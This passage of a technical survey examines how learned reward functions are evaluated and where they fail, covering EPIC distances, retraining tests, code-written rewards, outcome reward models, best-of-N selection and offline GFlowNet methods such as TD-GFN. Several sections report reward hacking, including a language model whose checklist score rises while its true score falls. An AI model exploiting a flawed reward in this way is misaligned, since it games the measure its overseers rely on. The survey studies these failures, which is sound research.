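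Missing transitions cause a similar problem. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) gave every transition among eight states a reward of 1 and added random shaping. EPIC's conversion should map all the shaped versions to the same value. It did so when the sample contained every transition, but the results had a standard deviation of 2.8 with 33% of transitions missing and 7.4 with 77% missing. The paper's own distance, SRRD, adds further averages over transitions present in the sample, and it was more stable. Missing transitions are normal in recorded datasets. On a ten-by-ten grid where an agent can move only to neighbouring squares, for example, more than 95% of the state pairs never occur.

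A reward can have a STARC distance of exactly 0 from the true reward and still be unsafe for comparing steps or applying a cut-off. The reward with the wrong anchor at B is an example, so a benchmark for those uses has to compare the step rewards themselves, as in the bus-engine experiments. If the environment might change, it helps to compute the distance in the new environment. With the extra option of stopping at A for a reward of zero, the distance between the original and shifted rewards is about 0.52.

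### Training a new policy from scratch

Most papers test a reward by training a policy on it and measuring the policy's true return. In adversarial methods, the reward changes while the policy trains alongside it, so that policy's success doesn't show that the final reward can train a new policy. A stricter test is to freeze the final reward and train another policy on it from scratch.

Gleave and colleagues did this in the maze from the original AIRL experiments, where an agent has to get around a wall. Returns closer to zero are better. "Mirage" is a reward they designed to fool the tests.

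| Reward | EPIC distance, expert data | EPIC distance, mixed data | Learner trained alongside | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from step labels | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.10 | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.52 | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.93 | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
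| Mirage | 0.00 | 0.40 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Both AIRL learners solved the maze, but new policies trained on their final rewards failed even with the wall in its original place. This contradicts Fu and colleagues' finding that the state-only reward transfers to the changed maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards were reasonable on the transitions the original learners made but not on those an untrained policy makes.

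McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found a similar failure with rewards learned from preferences. On HalfCheetah, they varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of data collection. More training gave a better first policy but a reward that was worse for training new policies. They think this is because nearly all the later data came from good behaviour, so the reward model learned little about how to get from bad behaviour to good. Expert demonstrations have the same shortcoming.

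In a second environment, the agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms, and the data contained little from the other room. Single reward networks sometimes gave that other room a spuriously high reward, and almost as many new policies did much worse than the first policy as did much better. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) found that a reward for a glucose-monitoring task worked for new policies with different random seeds, but performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during reward learning.

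Retraining can also make a good reward look bad if the learning algorithm is poor, or a bad reward look good if its errors don't matter in the test environment. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an inferred reward that ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on either ranking goes to A. If A becomes unreachable, the agent trained on the inferred reward goes to C, the user's last choice. Retraining in a changed environment is therefore a much better test than retraining in the original one, though it covers only the changes someone thought to make.

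### Small average error, large loss

Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Expert trajectories almost never go near that spot, so on expert data Mirage's distance from the true reward is only 0.00005. A policy trained on Mirage does about as badly as one trained on the worst AIRL reward.

The same problem arises in the running example if we add a third option at A, a step to a dead end w with a true reward of −5. A soft-optimal demonstrator takes this step in about one trajectory in 1,200. Suppose the inferred reward is exact everywhere else but gives this step +2. The error on the step is 7, but the step makes up only 0.04% of recorded transitions, so the mean squared error is about 0.02. A policy that maximises the inferred reward goes to w every time and gets the worst result available.

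If the true reward for w is −10 instead, the mistake does more harm, but the mean squared error falls to 0.0004. The demonstrator takes a step exponentially less often as its reward falls, and this outweighs the growth in the squared error. An average over the demonstrator's data is therefore least sensitive to the mistakes that could do the most harm.

Theorems that link error on the data to loss account for this by multiplying the error by a coverage coefficient, which is large when a policy relies on actions that are rare in the data. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives such bounds for one-step decisions. For a policy that simply maximises the learned reward, the coefficient has to account for every policy that the learned reward might favour. A pessimistic policy, which penalises uncertain actions, needs the data to cover only the best policy well. But setting the right amount of pessimism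 requires knowing how the data were collected and having a useful bound on how badly the reward model could fit.

If the rules of the process are known, the practical response is to optimise the reward hard in simulation and see where the policy goes. This can reveal a fault, such as an agent staying behind a wall, even when the true reward is unknown. Mixed data also helped in the maze. Mirage's distance rose to 0.40 when Gleave and colleagues combined expert and random trajectories.

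### Reading the reward

We can also examine which inputs a learned reward depends on. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) uses saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In a small gridworld, a learned reward closely matched the true one on the training transitions, but the saliency map suggested that the learned reward relied on the wrong features. Tests in altered environments confirmed this. The rewards were distorted in one environment but still led to a good policy, while in another they would have led the agent to an object that destroys the goal.

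*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for such maps by writing the reward as a Python program. A language model generates several reward functions from expert and random trajectories, and an evolutionary search then improves them. The search scores each function with AIRL's discriminator objective and gives the language model the states that the function scored wrongly. A policy trained on the best function can also supply new negative examples. The MuJoCo runs did this for ten rounds, so they weren't offline, but the runs on BabyAI (simple maze puzzles) and on Android phone tasks used only fixed data.

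The table gives average returns for MuJoCo and success rates for BabyAI. GAIL had 200 expert trajectories per task on MuJoCo and 2,000 on BabyAI, where GRACE had eight.

| Task | Policy trained on true reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,056 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 5,521 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 6,521 |
| BabyAI: go to a door | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| BabyAI: open the matching door | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
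| BabyAI: one reward for many tasks | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

Sapora and colleagues also report an accuracy of 1.0 on every BabyAI task and on the Android data. This accuracy means the reward scored expert states above negative ones, which is much weaker than matching the true reward. On BabyAI, only the last state of each expert trajectory counted as expert, so a function that just recognises success would reach 1.0. On the matching-door task, policies trained on the inferred reward succeeded less than half as often as those trained on the true reward. On Android, the experts used the Clock app and the negative examples came from other apps, which makes the two easy to tell apart. Policies trained on the resulting rewards still learned three clock tasks in AndroidWorld, a phone simulator.

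The main benefit of writing a reward as code is that a person can check it. The published reward for setting a timer gives 0.2 for opening the Timer tab, more for each correct digit, and 100 when all the digits match, whether or not the timer is running. Anyone who wanted the timer running would quickly see the problem. In one BabyAI reward, an agent that stands next to its target without facing it earns 0.5 per step. Episodes last at most 100 steps, so standing there earns at most 50, compared with 100 for success. Sapora and colleagues also found reward functions that ignored the order in which the agent should open two doors, and fixed such errors by adding a suitable negative example.

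But readable code doesn't show where its numbers came from. When a reward trained policies poorly, the researchers told the language model to reshape it so that it rose steadily along expert trajectories. The partial rewards therefore reflect progress as the language model defined it, and don't measure what the demonstrator valued. The approach also works poorly with images and long lists of numbers, which may explain the Humanoid result.

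### Checks without a true reward

Outside benchmarks, one option is to infer the reward several times, with different random seeds, resampled trajectories and different methods. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping the results by EPIC distance and trusting large groups more. Disagreement is a clear warning, especially about steps that are rare in the record, but agreement is weaker evidence because methods that share an assumption also share its errors. For example, runs that assume a soft-optimal demonstrator will agree on the wrong reward for the demonstrator who picks at random one time in five, however many runs there are. Using a cut-off also requires the raw step rewards to agree.

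Another test is to change each assumption by a plausible amount and see which conclusions still hold. In the running example, if the anchor B → y is worth δ instead of 0, the inferred reward for B → z becomes log 2 + δ. This exceeds the reward for A → x once δ is greater than log 2, or about 0.69. Someone who is confident that the rewards for the two steps to y differ by less than log 2 can trust the ranking without knowing either value exactly. The same test works for the discount, the noise level and any penalty used to choose among equivalent rewards.

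Finally, an expert can review individual steps. Their time is best spent on steps that a policy trained on the reward uses often but the demonstrator rarely took, and on steps close to a planned cut-off. If asked how good the move to A is, most people would probably count the chance of reaching x, which belongs to Q and not to the step reward. Asking them to compare two options in the same state avoids this problem, because their answer can be checked against the soft advantages. However, only comparisons between states can show whether the anchors are right.

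## How a learned terminal reward model gives guidance

When finished results have scores, another option is to train a terminal reward model on the scored results and use its predictions as the reward. This model is called a proxy in work on GFlowNets and an outcome reward model in work on language models.

### Training on finished results

Each training example is a finished result x with its measured score R, such as a molecule and how strongly it blocks a protein. Training adjusts the model R̂ to minimise the average of (R̂(x) − R)². If people find it easier to compare two results than to score one, each example is instead a pair of results with the preferred one marked, and training makes the observed preferences as likely as possible, using the same formula as T-REX. The model outputs one number per finished result, and a search program can query it millions of times without another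 measurement.

A model with a small squared error can still rank the wrong design first. Suppose three designs have true scores of 1, 2 and 3. Predictions of 11, 12 and 13 have a mean squared error of 100 but put the designs in the right order. Predictions of 1, 2.6 and 2.4 have an error of only 0.24 but place the second design above the best one. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) therefore argues for training the model to rank designs correctly, especially the best ones.

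### How the number reaches individual steps

A program that only has to choose among finished candidates can use best-of-N selection, which generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest R̂. This needs no step scores. Training a generator is harder because it chooses one step at a time. The basic policy gradient method runs the current policy, scores each result and subtracts the average score. It then raises or lowers the probability of every step in its trajectory in proportion to the difference.

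In the running example, suppose R̂ correctly gives log 4 to x, log 2 to z and 0 to y. A policy that chooses evenly scores 0.52 on average. A trajectory through A to y scores 0.52 below this average, so the update makes both of its steps less likely, including the good move to A. Over many trajectories, the updates still favor A, because trajectories through A average 0.69 and those through B average 0.35.

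A value function, a second model that predicts the final score from a partial result, reduces the noise. The score of a step is the change in this prediction, so the move to A earns 0.69 − 0.52 = 0.17, whatever happens next. PPO, the algorithm that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes for training language models on human preferences, also penalises the policy for drifting from a fixed reference model.

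Return redistribution divides the final score among the steps before the policy trains on it. RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2018) trains a network to predict the final score as a trajectory unfolds, and rewards each step with the change in the prediction. *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (2020) uses a simpler rule that gives each step the average final score of all the trajectories that contain it.

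A third method reads step scores out of a model trained only on outcomes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, define the score of a finished answer as β log(π(answer)/π_ref(answer)), where π is the language model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model and β is a constant. Training fits this score to the outcome labels. The log probability of an answer is a sum over its steps, so the score splits into one term per step, β log(π(step)/π_ref(step)). The sum of these terms up to any point in the answer is

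β log E[exp(R̂/β)]

where R̂ is the score of the finished answer and E averages over the ways π_ref might complete it. This is a kind of soft value. It approaches the average final score when β is very large and the best possible one when β is close to zero.

The table shows the results of the three methods on the running example. The first two use the 800 recorded trajectories. We calculated the implicit rewards assuming β = 1, a reference model that chooses evenly, and a perfect fit to the differences in score.

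| Step | RUDDER | Guidance reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| start → A | 0.24 | 1.11 | 0.22 |
| start → B | −0.40 | 0.46 | −0.29 |
| A → x | 0.28 | 1.39 | 0.47 |
| A → y | −1.11 | 0 | −0.92 |
| B → y | −0.46 | 0 | −0.41 |
| B → z | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

RUDDER and the implicit rewards shift every path's total by the same amount, so they are equivalent to potential shaping of the terminal score. The guidance rewards are not, because they give the two paths to y totals of 1.11 and 0.46 even though both paths end in the same result. Each guidance reward here is the recorded policy's action value Q, and adding up Q values counts the final score more than once.

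This can lead a learner to the wrong result. Suppose z is worth 1.2, and the recorded policy reaches the better result one time in ten from A and nine times in ten from B. The guidance rewards then total 1.52 for the path to x and 2.28 for the path to z, although x is still better. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that with Q as the step reward, the resulting policy can lose at least a third of the maximum possible total. Using the advantage Q − V of any policy as the step reward preserves the best policy.

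Guidance rewards still helped on simulated robots that received no reward until the end of each episode. With the same learning algorithm, they raised the return from 235 to 2,981 on Hopper and from −123 to 6,844 on HalfCheetah. These tests weren't offline, since the learner kept adding its own trajectories to the data.

Yuan and colleagues used implicit rewards to choose among 4, 16 or 64 answers to maths problems. The best version chose correctly 50.4% of the time on average, compared with 47.8% for a method that labels each step by sampling many ways to finish the answer. The sampling method needed about 39 times as much computation as another implicit version, which reached 48.4%. Choosing by the reference model's log probabilities, with no further training, reached 45.8%, so training on outcomes added less than five percentage points.

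*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) uses outcomes to fix the vanishing signal in GAIL. Its classifier separates successful trajectories from failed ones, whereas GAIL's separates the demonstrator's from the learner's. Success and failure remain different however good the learner becomes, so Mu, Liu and Su could reuse the rewards to train robots on objects that were not in the original tasks.

### Optimisation finds the overestimates

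A terminal reward model is most reliable near its training data, but a search for better results tends to move away from that data. In offline GFlowNet training, the generator builds new objects and the reward model, or proxy, scores them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Proxy* that errors on unfamiliar objects can pass into the generator's updates. Optimisation also makes errors worse by favouring results that the model overrates.

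*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs.

| Output | Share of samples | True quality | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The model ranks the two common outputs correctly, so best-of-N selection helps when N is small. The expected true quality rises from 0.74 with one sample to 0.84 with four. But a larger batch is more likely to contain the bad output, which best-of-N always selects when it appears. The expected quality falls to 0.73 with 20 samples and 0.47 with 100, even though the model's score for the chosen output keeps rising.

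An imperfect model doesn't always cause such a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a model still selects the right results if it overrates everything by the same amount.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a language model on medical questions, with a reward based on a checklist of criteria and a separate test to measure true quality. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the true score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the true score had fallen to about 28%, while the checklist score had risen to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak. These runs show that optimisation can exploit a flawed reward, but because the checklist wasn't a model trained on scores, they don't show how the amount of training data affects the problem.

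Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, directly studied the effect of the amount of training data. They treated a large reward model's score as the true score and used it to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller models on these labels and used each one to choose the best of N new answers, with N up to 8,192. For each model, they recorded the highest average true score at any N.

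This peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model with noiseless labels, that formula explained 99% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57%. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. A formula with log M fitted almost as well, so the evidence for sharply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

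They also prove, for a simplified model with normally distributed scores, that the gain in true score is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of the true scores, p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question, and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the original one. Once K exceeds the log term, moving further from the original policy can't raise this limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Finding the actual peak requires the true score, which a user normally doesn't have.

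One defence is to give no reward to unfamiliar results. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, designed molecules to block EGFR, a protein that some cancer drugs target. Without restrictions, the predicted scores rose while the designs moved far from the training data. The team then set the reward to zero for any molecule that was too different from its nearest training example. The new designs scored well and shared a characteristic substructure with known EGFR drugs. But this restriction would also reject a good drug of a completely new kind, much as penalised step rewards do.

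### Scores compared with demonstrations

A terminal reward model is trained on scores, which show how good each result is regardless of who produced it. It can therefore learn from bad results as well as good ones, and it can rank a new result above everything in its training data. IRL needs no scores, but the reward it infers reflects the demonstrator's aims. If a chemist chose molecules that were easy to make, the inferred reward will favour such molecules, even if the user wants the most effective drug.

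In a deterministic process without discounting, behaviour determines only the path totals, so an inferred step reward contains no more information about which path is better than a terminal score would. In the running example, the 400 trajectories to x and 200 to z let us estimate the gap between their totals with a typical error of √(1/400 + 1/200) ≈ 0.09. If each trajectory instead had a score with random noise of standard deviation 1, comparing the average scores would give the same typical error. More accurate scores would give a better estimate, and using scores wouldn't require the demonstrator to be soft-optimal.

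Step rewards can still speed up learning by giving feedback sooner, if the potentials put some of the reward on early steps. They can also help a model generalise. If an object takes ten steps with ten options each, and every step contributes independently, 100 step rewards are enough to score every possible object. This benefit comes from assuming independence, not from IRL, so a terminal reward model that adds up step scores would have it too.

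### Are outcome labels harder to learn from than step labels?

Jia and colleagues analyse a model of this kind. They compare an offline dataset that gives the true reward of every step with one that gives only each trajectory's total, R. In the second case, they choose the step rewards r̂ that minimise the sum over trajectories of

(Σₜ r̂(sₜ,aₜ) − R)²

Suppose there are N trajectories of H steps, with totals between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the predicted value of a policy π is then at most a constant times

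H^(3/2) · √(C · log(m/δ) / N)

Here m is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often π takes an action in a state to how often the policy that produced the data does so.

Comparing whole trajectories would give a far larger ratio. Suppose each trajectory in the data has ten steps, with one of ten options chosen uniformly at random at each step, and π always makes the same ten choices. Its trajectory is ten billion times as common under π as in the data. But if the rewards depend only on the step number and the option chosen, the state can be just the step number. Each of π's actions is then only ten times as common under π as in the data, so C = 10.

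The smaller ratio is enough because what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the process got there. If the errors in r̂ before a common state varied between trajectories, the errors after it couldn't cancel all of them. So if the total errors are small, the errors before and after each common state must be nearly constant across trajectories. r̂ will then also have a small total error on a new policy that recombines well-covered steps. But these constants act like potentials, so r̂ may still be unsuitable for comparing steps in different states.

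Learning a nearly optimal policy from step labels also requires data proportional to C. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome labels are no harder to learn from than step labels, up to a power of H. The practical difference could still be large, since their bound on the number of trajectories grows as H³, which is a million for 100 steps. Under different assumptions, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates that step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about 7 for 20 steps and 22 for 100.

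Experiments on maths problems have given mixed results. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that step labels clearly beat outcome labels at every amount of data tested. Yuan and colleagues found no gain from adding step labels to their outcome-trained model, although their step labels were noisy.

The theorem guarantees a good final policy only if the learner is pessimistic or the data cover every policy it might choose. If the labels are pairwise preferences, the error bound includes a factor of exp(2v), where v is the range of possible totals. When v = 5, the factor is about 22,000.

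The result doesn't carry over fully to online learning, where the learner collects its own data. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) construct two-step processes with known rules and a reward that has d parameters. The number of episodes the learner needs grows roughly as d² if it observes the reward at each step, but exponentially in d if it observes only the outcome.

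For language models, C can be as large as the ratio for whole trajectories, because the state contains all the text so far. A program that searches for new objects has a similar problem if its state is the partial object. If the policy that produced the recorded trajectories never builds an object, C is infinite for any policy that does, and the theorem gives no guarantee about that object's score.

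## Step rewards against a terminal reward model in offline GFlowNets

The most direct comparison of inferred step rewards with a terminal reward model comes from work on GFlowNets (generative flow networks), which build objects such as molecules or protein sequences one piece at a time. A GFlowNet is trained to produce each finished object x with probability proportional to a positive score R(x), so an object with a score of 4 should appear twice as often as one with a score of 2. An ordinary reinforcement learner would produce only the best object. Chemists often prefer variety, because the molecule with the best score may be impossible to synthesise.

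### Scores as flows

The possible steps form a graph without cycles. Each node is a partial or finished object, and each edge is a step that adds something to an object. A GFlowNet assigns every edge a number called its flow. The total flow into a finished object must equal its score, and the total flow into a partial object must equal the total flow out of it. The generator picks each step in proportion to its flow.

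In the running example, let R(x) = 4, R(y) = 2 and R(z) = 2, and let y receive half of its flow from A and half from B. Then the flow is 4 + 1 = 5 through A, 1 + 2 = 3 through B and 8 through the start. The generator goes to A with probability 5/8 and from there to x with probability 4/5. These are the demonstrator's original probabilities, so a GFlowNet could have produced the 800 trajectories.

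The even split at y was a free choice. If all of y's flow came through B, A and B would carry 4 each, and the three objects would still appear in the right proportions. This choice is described by the backward policy P_B(s|s′), the share of the flow into s′ that comes from s, which is called a parent of s′. Once P_B is fixed, the scores determine all the flows.

In practice a neural network predicts the flows, and training reduces the mismatches. The flow-matching objective compares inflow with outflow at each node. Another objective, trajectory balance, compares the two sides of

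Z · Π π(s′|s) = R(x) · Π P_B(s|s′)

where the products run over the steps of one trajectory, π is the generator's policy and Z is the total score of all objects.

Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, proved that a GFlowNet's policy is the soft-optimal policy when each step has a reward of log P_B(s|s′) and each finished object has a final reward of log R(x), without discounting. If V(s′) = log F(s′), where F(s′) is the flow through s′, then exp Q for the step from s to s′ is P_B(s|s′)F(s′), which is the flow on that edge. The flows on the edges out of s sum to F(s), so V(s) = log F(s), and the soft-optimal policy chooses each edge with the same probability as the GFlowNet. The value at the start is log Z, as *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) restates.

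Researchers had previously thought that the equivalence held only on trees, where each object has only one route. With log R(x) as the only reward, a soft-optimal policy produces each object in proportion to its score times the number of routes to it. In the example, it would produce y 40% of the time instead of the correct 25%. The backward term fixes this by subtracting log 2 from the total reward of each route to y.

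The equivalence means that IRL can be applied to trajectories from a GFlowNet. It also means that the step rewards change with the choice of P_B, even when the scores of the finished objects stay the same. The formulas in *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization* (2024) show this dependence on P_B explicitly.

### Training from a fixed record

A GFlowNet normally proposes new objects during training and has them scored. When only recorded scores are available, a terminal reward model, or proxy, usually scores the new objects instead. The alternative is to train only on recorded trajectories, but these miss much of the graph, and Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026) point out in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* that training can't enforce balance in regions it never visits.

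*Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets* (2022) mixed recorded trajectories with new ones that a proxy scored. It warned that recorded trajectories alone can give poor results because they are unlikely to cover the space. *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) trained generators on 90% of the available objects. They converged to the right distribution on grids but struggled on tasks that build graphs.

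*COFlowNet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) deals with the gaps by discouraging steps that the record does not contain. It adds two penalties to the flow-matching error at each node, one for inflow along unrecorded edges and one for outflow along them. If the record contained no step from B to z, COFlowNet would push the flow on that edge towards zero, however good z might be.

The table compares COFlowNet with a proxy-trained GFlowNet. Both use quantile matching, which predicts a range of possible flows for each edge and tends to make the results more varied.

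| Task and measure | Proxy-trained | COFlowNet |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules, 14,000 recorded: average score of the best 100 | 8.327 | 8.303 |
| Molecules, 300,000 recorded: average score of the best 100 | 8.402 | 8.373 |
| Peptides: average score of the best 100 | 0.895 | 0.878 |
| Peptides: average distance between the best 100 | 12.14 | 12.45 |
| Film lists: average score | 2.016 | 1.998 |
| Film lists: number of different films shown | 65.6 | 109.4 |

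With 300,000 molecules, the proxy-trained generator does narrowly better than COFlowNet on every score, but COFlowNet's molecules are more varied. This comparison favors the proxy-trained generator because the proxy also scored the molecules. With 14,000 molecules, a stronger model trained on the larger dataset did the scoring. The proxy-trained generator still had the better top 100, although COFlowNet was slightly ahead on the top 1,000. Avoiding unrecorded steps therefore doesn't by itself make a proxy unnecessary.

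### How TD-GFN works

Trajectory-Distilled GFlowNet (TD-GFN) tries to distinguish good unrecorded steps from bad ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proxy-Free GFlowNet*, first described the method, and the final version, *Beyond the Proxy*, appeared at the ICML conference in 2026. It works as follows:

1. Draw recorded trajectories with probability proportional to their final scores.
2. Train a learner and a discriminator on them in the style of GAIL. Take the discriminator's log-odds as the score of each edge.
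3. Collect the scores of steps that the learner would take. Delete every edge in the graph that scores more than K standard deviations below their mean, along with anything that is then cut off from the start.
4. Pick a recorded object that survived, with probability proportional to R(x). Walk backwards from it to the start, choosing each parent with probability proportional to the exponential of its edge score.
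5. Train the GFlowNet on these trajectories inside the pruned graph, using the recorded scores, and repeat from step 4.

The edge scores determine which steps the generator may take and which routes it trains on, but they never enter the loss. Chen and colleagues chose this indirect use because errors in the scores would otherwise pass into the flows, as errors in a proxy reward model do. The procedure runs offline because the graph's rules are known and the learner only has to choose steps from recorded states.

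The paper's formula for training the discriminator probably has its two labels swapped. As printed, it trains the discriminator to give a high D to the learner's steps and a low D to the recorded ones. The log-odds would then be lowest for the demonstrator's favourite steps, and pruning would delete those first. Everywhere else in the paper, a high score is a sign that the demonstrator prefers the step. The pseudocode doesn't resolve the conflict, because both networks minimize the same objective in it. Anyone who reimplements TD-GFN should check that recorded steps get high scores.

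### What the edge scores measure

The discriminator receives recorded and learned steps from the same states, so its best log-odds for a step are the log of the ratio of the demonstrator's probability of choosing that step to the learner's. As in GAIL, these log-odds shrink towards zero as the learner improves. An entropy bonus with a weight of only 0.01 keeps them from vanishing completely.

The theory of TD-GFN concerns a different quantity, the canonical edge reward log P_B(s|s′). If we fix the final reward at log R(x), every step reward that explains the demonstrator equals the canonical one plus potential shaping. To single out the canonical reward, Chen and colleagues add a normalisation, which requires that for every node s′ the exponentials of the rewards on its incoming edges sum to 1:

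Σ_p exp r(p,s′) = 1

Here p runs over the parents of s′. To see why this leaves only one reward, substitute r(p,s′) = log π(s′|p) + V(p) − V(s′), which gives

exp V(s′) = Σ_p exp V(p) · π(s′|p)

The probability of visiting s′ obeys the same equation, so exp V must be proportional to that probability. The scores of the finished objects fix the constant, so exp V(s) equals the flow F(s) and the reward is log P_B.

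Drawing trajectories in proportion to their scores doesn't change the canonical reward. If the record comes from a GFlowNet, the reweighted record looks like the output of another GFlowNet with the same P_B but with reward R(x)² instead of R(x). In the running example, the reweighted demonstrator makes x two-thirds of the time instead of half, but y still comes equally from A and B.

The table shows the flows, the canonical reward and the log-odds for the reweighted record, in which x, y and z have weights 16, 4 and 4. The last column assumes the learner still chooses evenly.

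| Edge | Flow | Canonical reward | Log-odds against an even learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| start → A | 18 | 0 | 0.41 |
| start → B | 6 | 0 | −0.69 |
| A → x | 16 | 0 | 0.58 |
| A → y | 2 | −0.69 | −1.50 |
| B → y | 2 | −0.69 | −0.41 |
| B → z | 4 | 0 | 0.29 |

The canonical reward measures how a node's flow divides among the edges into it and takes no account of quality. It is the same for the step to x as for the step to z, although x is worth twice as much, and it is low for the steps to y only because y has two parents. On a tree, every node except the start has a single parent, so P_B is always 1 and the canonical reward is 0 on every edge. With a perfect estimate of it, TD-GFN would have no edges to prune and no choice of route.

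The log-odds against the even learner are more useful for steering, because they favour steps that lead to good objects. But their usefulness depends on the learner being imperfect, and the theorems don't apply to them.

### How far the guarantees reach

Chen and colleagues prove that if every edge score is within ε of the canonical reward, the backward policy in step 4 is close to the true one. At any node, the total variation distance between them (the largest difference in the probability of any set of parents) is at most

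(exp(2ε) − 1)/2

For ε = 0.1, this is 0.11. The distance can never exceed 1, so the bound is empty once ε is above about 0.55.

The paper acknowledges in a remark that scores from a GAIL-style discriminator need not satisfy the normalisation, and says its guarantees require only that the scores be close to the canonical reward. That condition is demanding because potential shaping can move a score by any amount. The potentials Φ(A) = log 5 and Φ(B) = log 3 used earlier would make the backward sampler reach y through A 3/8 of the time instead of the correct 1/2. This error would do limited harm because a GFlowNet can match the scores with any backward policy, so the sampler would train on different routes to the same objects.

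Pruning can do more damage because it changes which objects the generator can make. An object can still be made if at least one route to it has no edge below the cut-off. The remaining objects' target probabilities keep their ratios. The total variation distance between the old and new targets is the deleted objects' share of the total score.

For the canonical rewards in the table, with steps drawn from the reweighted demonstrator, the cut-off is −0.25 for K = 1 and −0.44 for K = 2. Both would delete the two edges into y. The generator could then no longer produce y, which has a quarter of the total score, but could still produce z, which has the same score as y. With the log-odds in the last column, the cut-off for K = 1 is −1.03, which deletes only A → y, so the generator can still produce all three objects. For K = 0.5 the cut-off is −0.64, which also deletes start → B and leaves x as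 the only object it can produce.

The canonical reward also doesn't explain how pruning could steer a generator towards good objects. If no node has more than m parents, each node has at least one incoming edge with a canonical reward of −log m or higher. We can follow such edges back to the start from any object. A cut-off below −log m therefore removes some routes but leaves every object reachable, good or bad. The paper's result that high-scoring objects survive assumes that every edge on every route to a better object has a higher guaranteed minimum reward. Nothing in the definition of log P_B makes that likely.

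If all the scores shrink by the same factor when the learner improves, the pruning rule still removes the same edges, because the mean and standard deviation of the scores shrink by that factor too. The backward sampler lacks this practical strength, because shrinking scores make it choose parents more evenly.

### Results on grids

In the Hypergrid test, the generator starts at one corner of a four-dimensional grid with eight positions per side. At each step, it either raises one coordinate by 1 or stops. Most of the 4,096 cells score 0.001. The highest-scoring cells score about 2.5 and lie in 16 separate regions, called modes.

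With 1,500 trajectories from a well-trained GFlowNet, TD-GFN found all 16 modes within 5,000 state visits, about six times faster than the other methods. It also matched the target distribution more than twice as fast as COFlowNet, the strongest competitor. It kept its lead when Chen and colleagues added an equal number of random trajectories, cut the data to a tenth, or took the data from a half-trained GFlowNet.

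The "Bad" dataset came from a GFlowNet trained on R^(−0.1), which gave worse cells higher scores. It covered only 6 of the 16 modes, and TD-GFN still found the other 10. This shows that the method can find modes missing from its data, but the dataset is a weaker test than its name suggests. The exponent of −0.1 makes the worst cells only about 2.2 times as likely as the best ones, so the demonstrator chose cells almost at random. Sampling its trajectories in proportion to R then gives a distribution proportional to R^0.9, which is close to the intended target.

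The method also worked on larger grids. On a two-dimensional grid with 256 positions per side, it found all four modes from 100 trajectories, including one missing from the Bad data. These grids are highly regular, which should make it easier for a network to extrapolate from the corners in its training data to the others. The main grid tests didn't include a generator trained with a proxy, so they show only that TD-GFN is better than other ways of using the record without a proxy, such as behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning.

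### Results against a proxy

Two tasks did include a proxy. One was designing antimicrobial peptides, short protein sequences of up to 50 amino acids. The dataset contained 3,219 peptides known to work and 4,761 that don't. Each method generated 5,000 sequences, and TD-GFN's best 100 had the highest scores and the greatest variety.

Peptides built from left to right form a tree, so the canonical reward is 0 throughout. The backward sampler can follow only one path from each peptide, so step 4 reduces to replaying recorded sequences in proportion to their scores. TD-GFN's advantage here must come from this replay or from pruning by scores that differ from the canonical reward. The "trajectories" are also just the letters of a finished peptide read in order, with no real demonstrator behind them.

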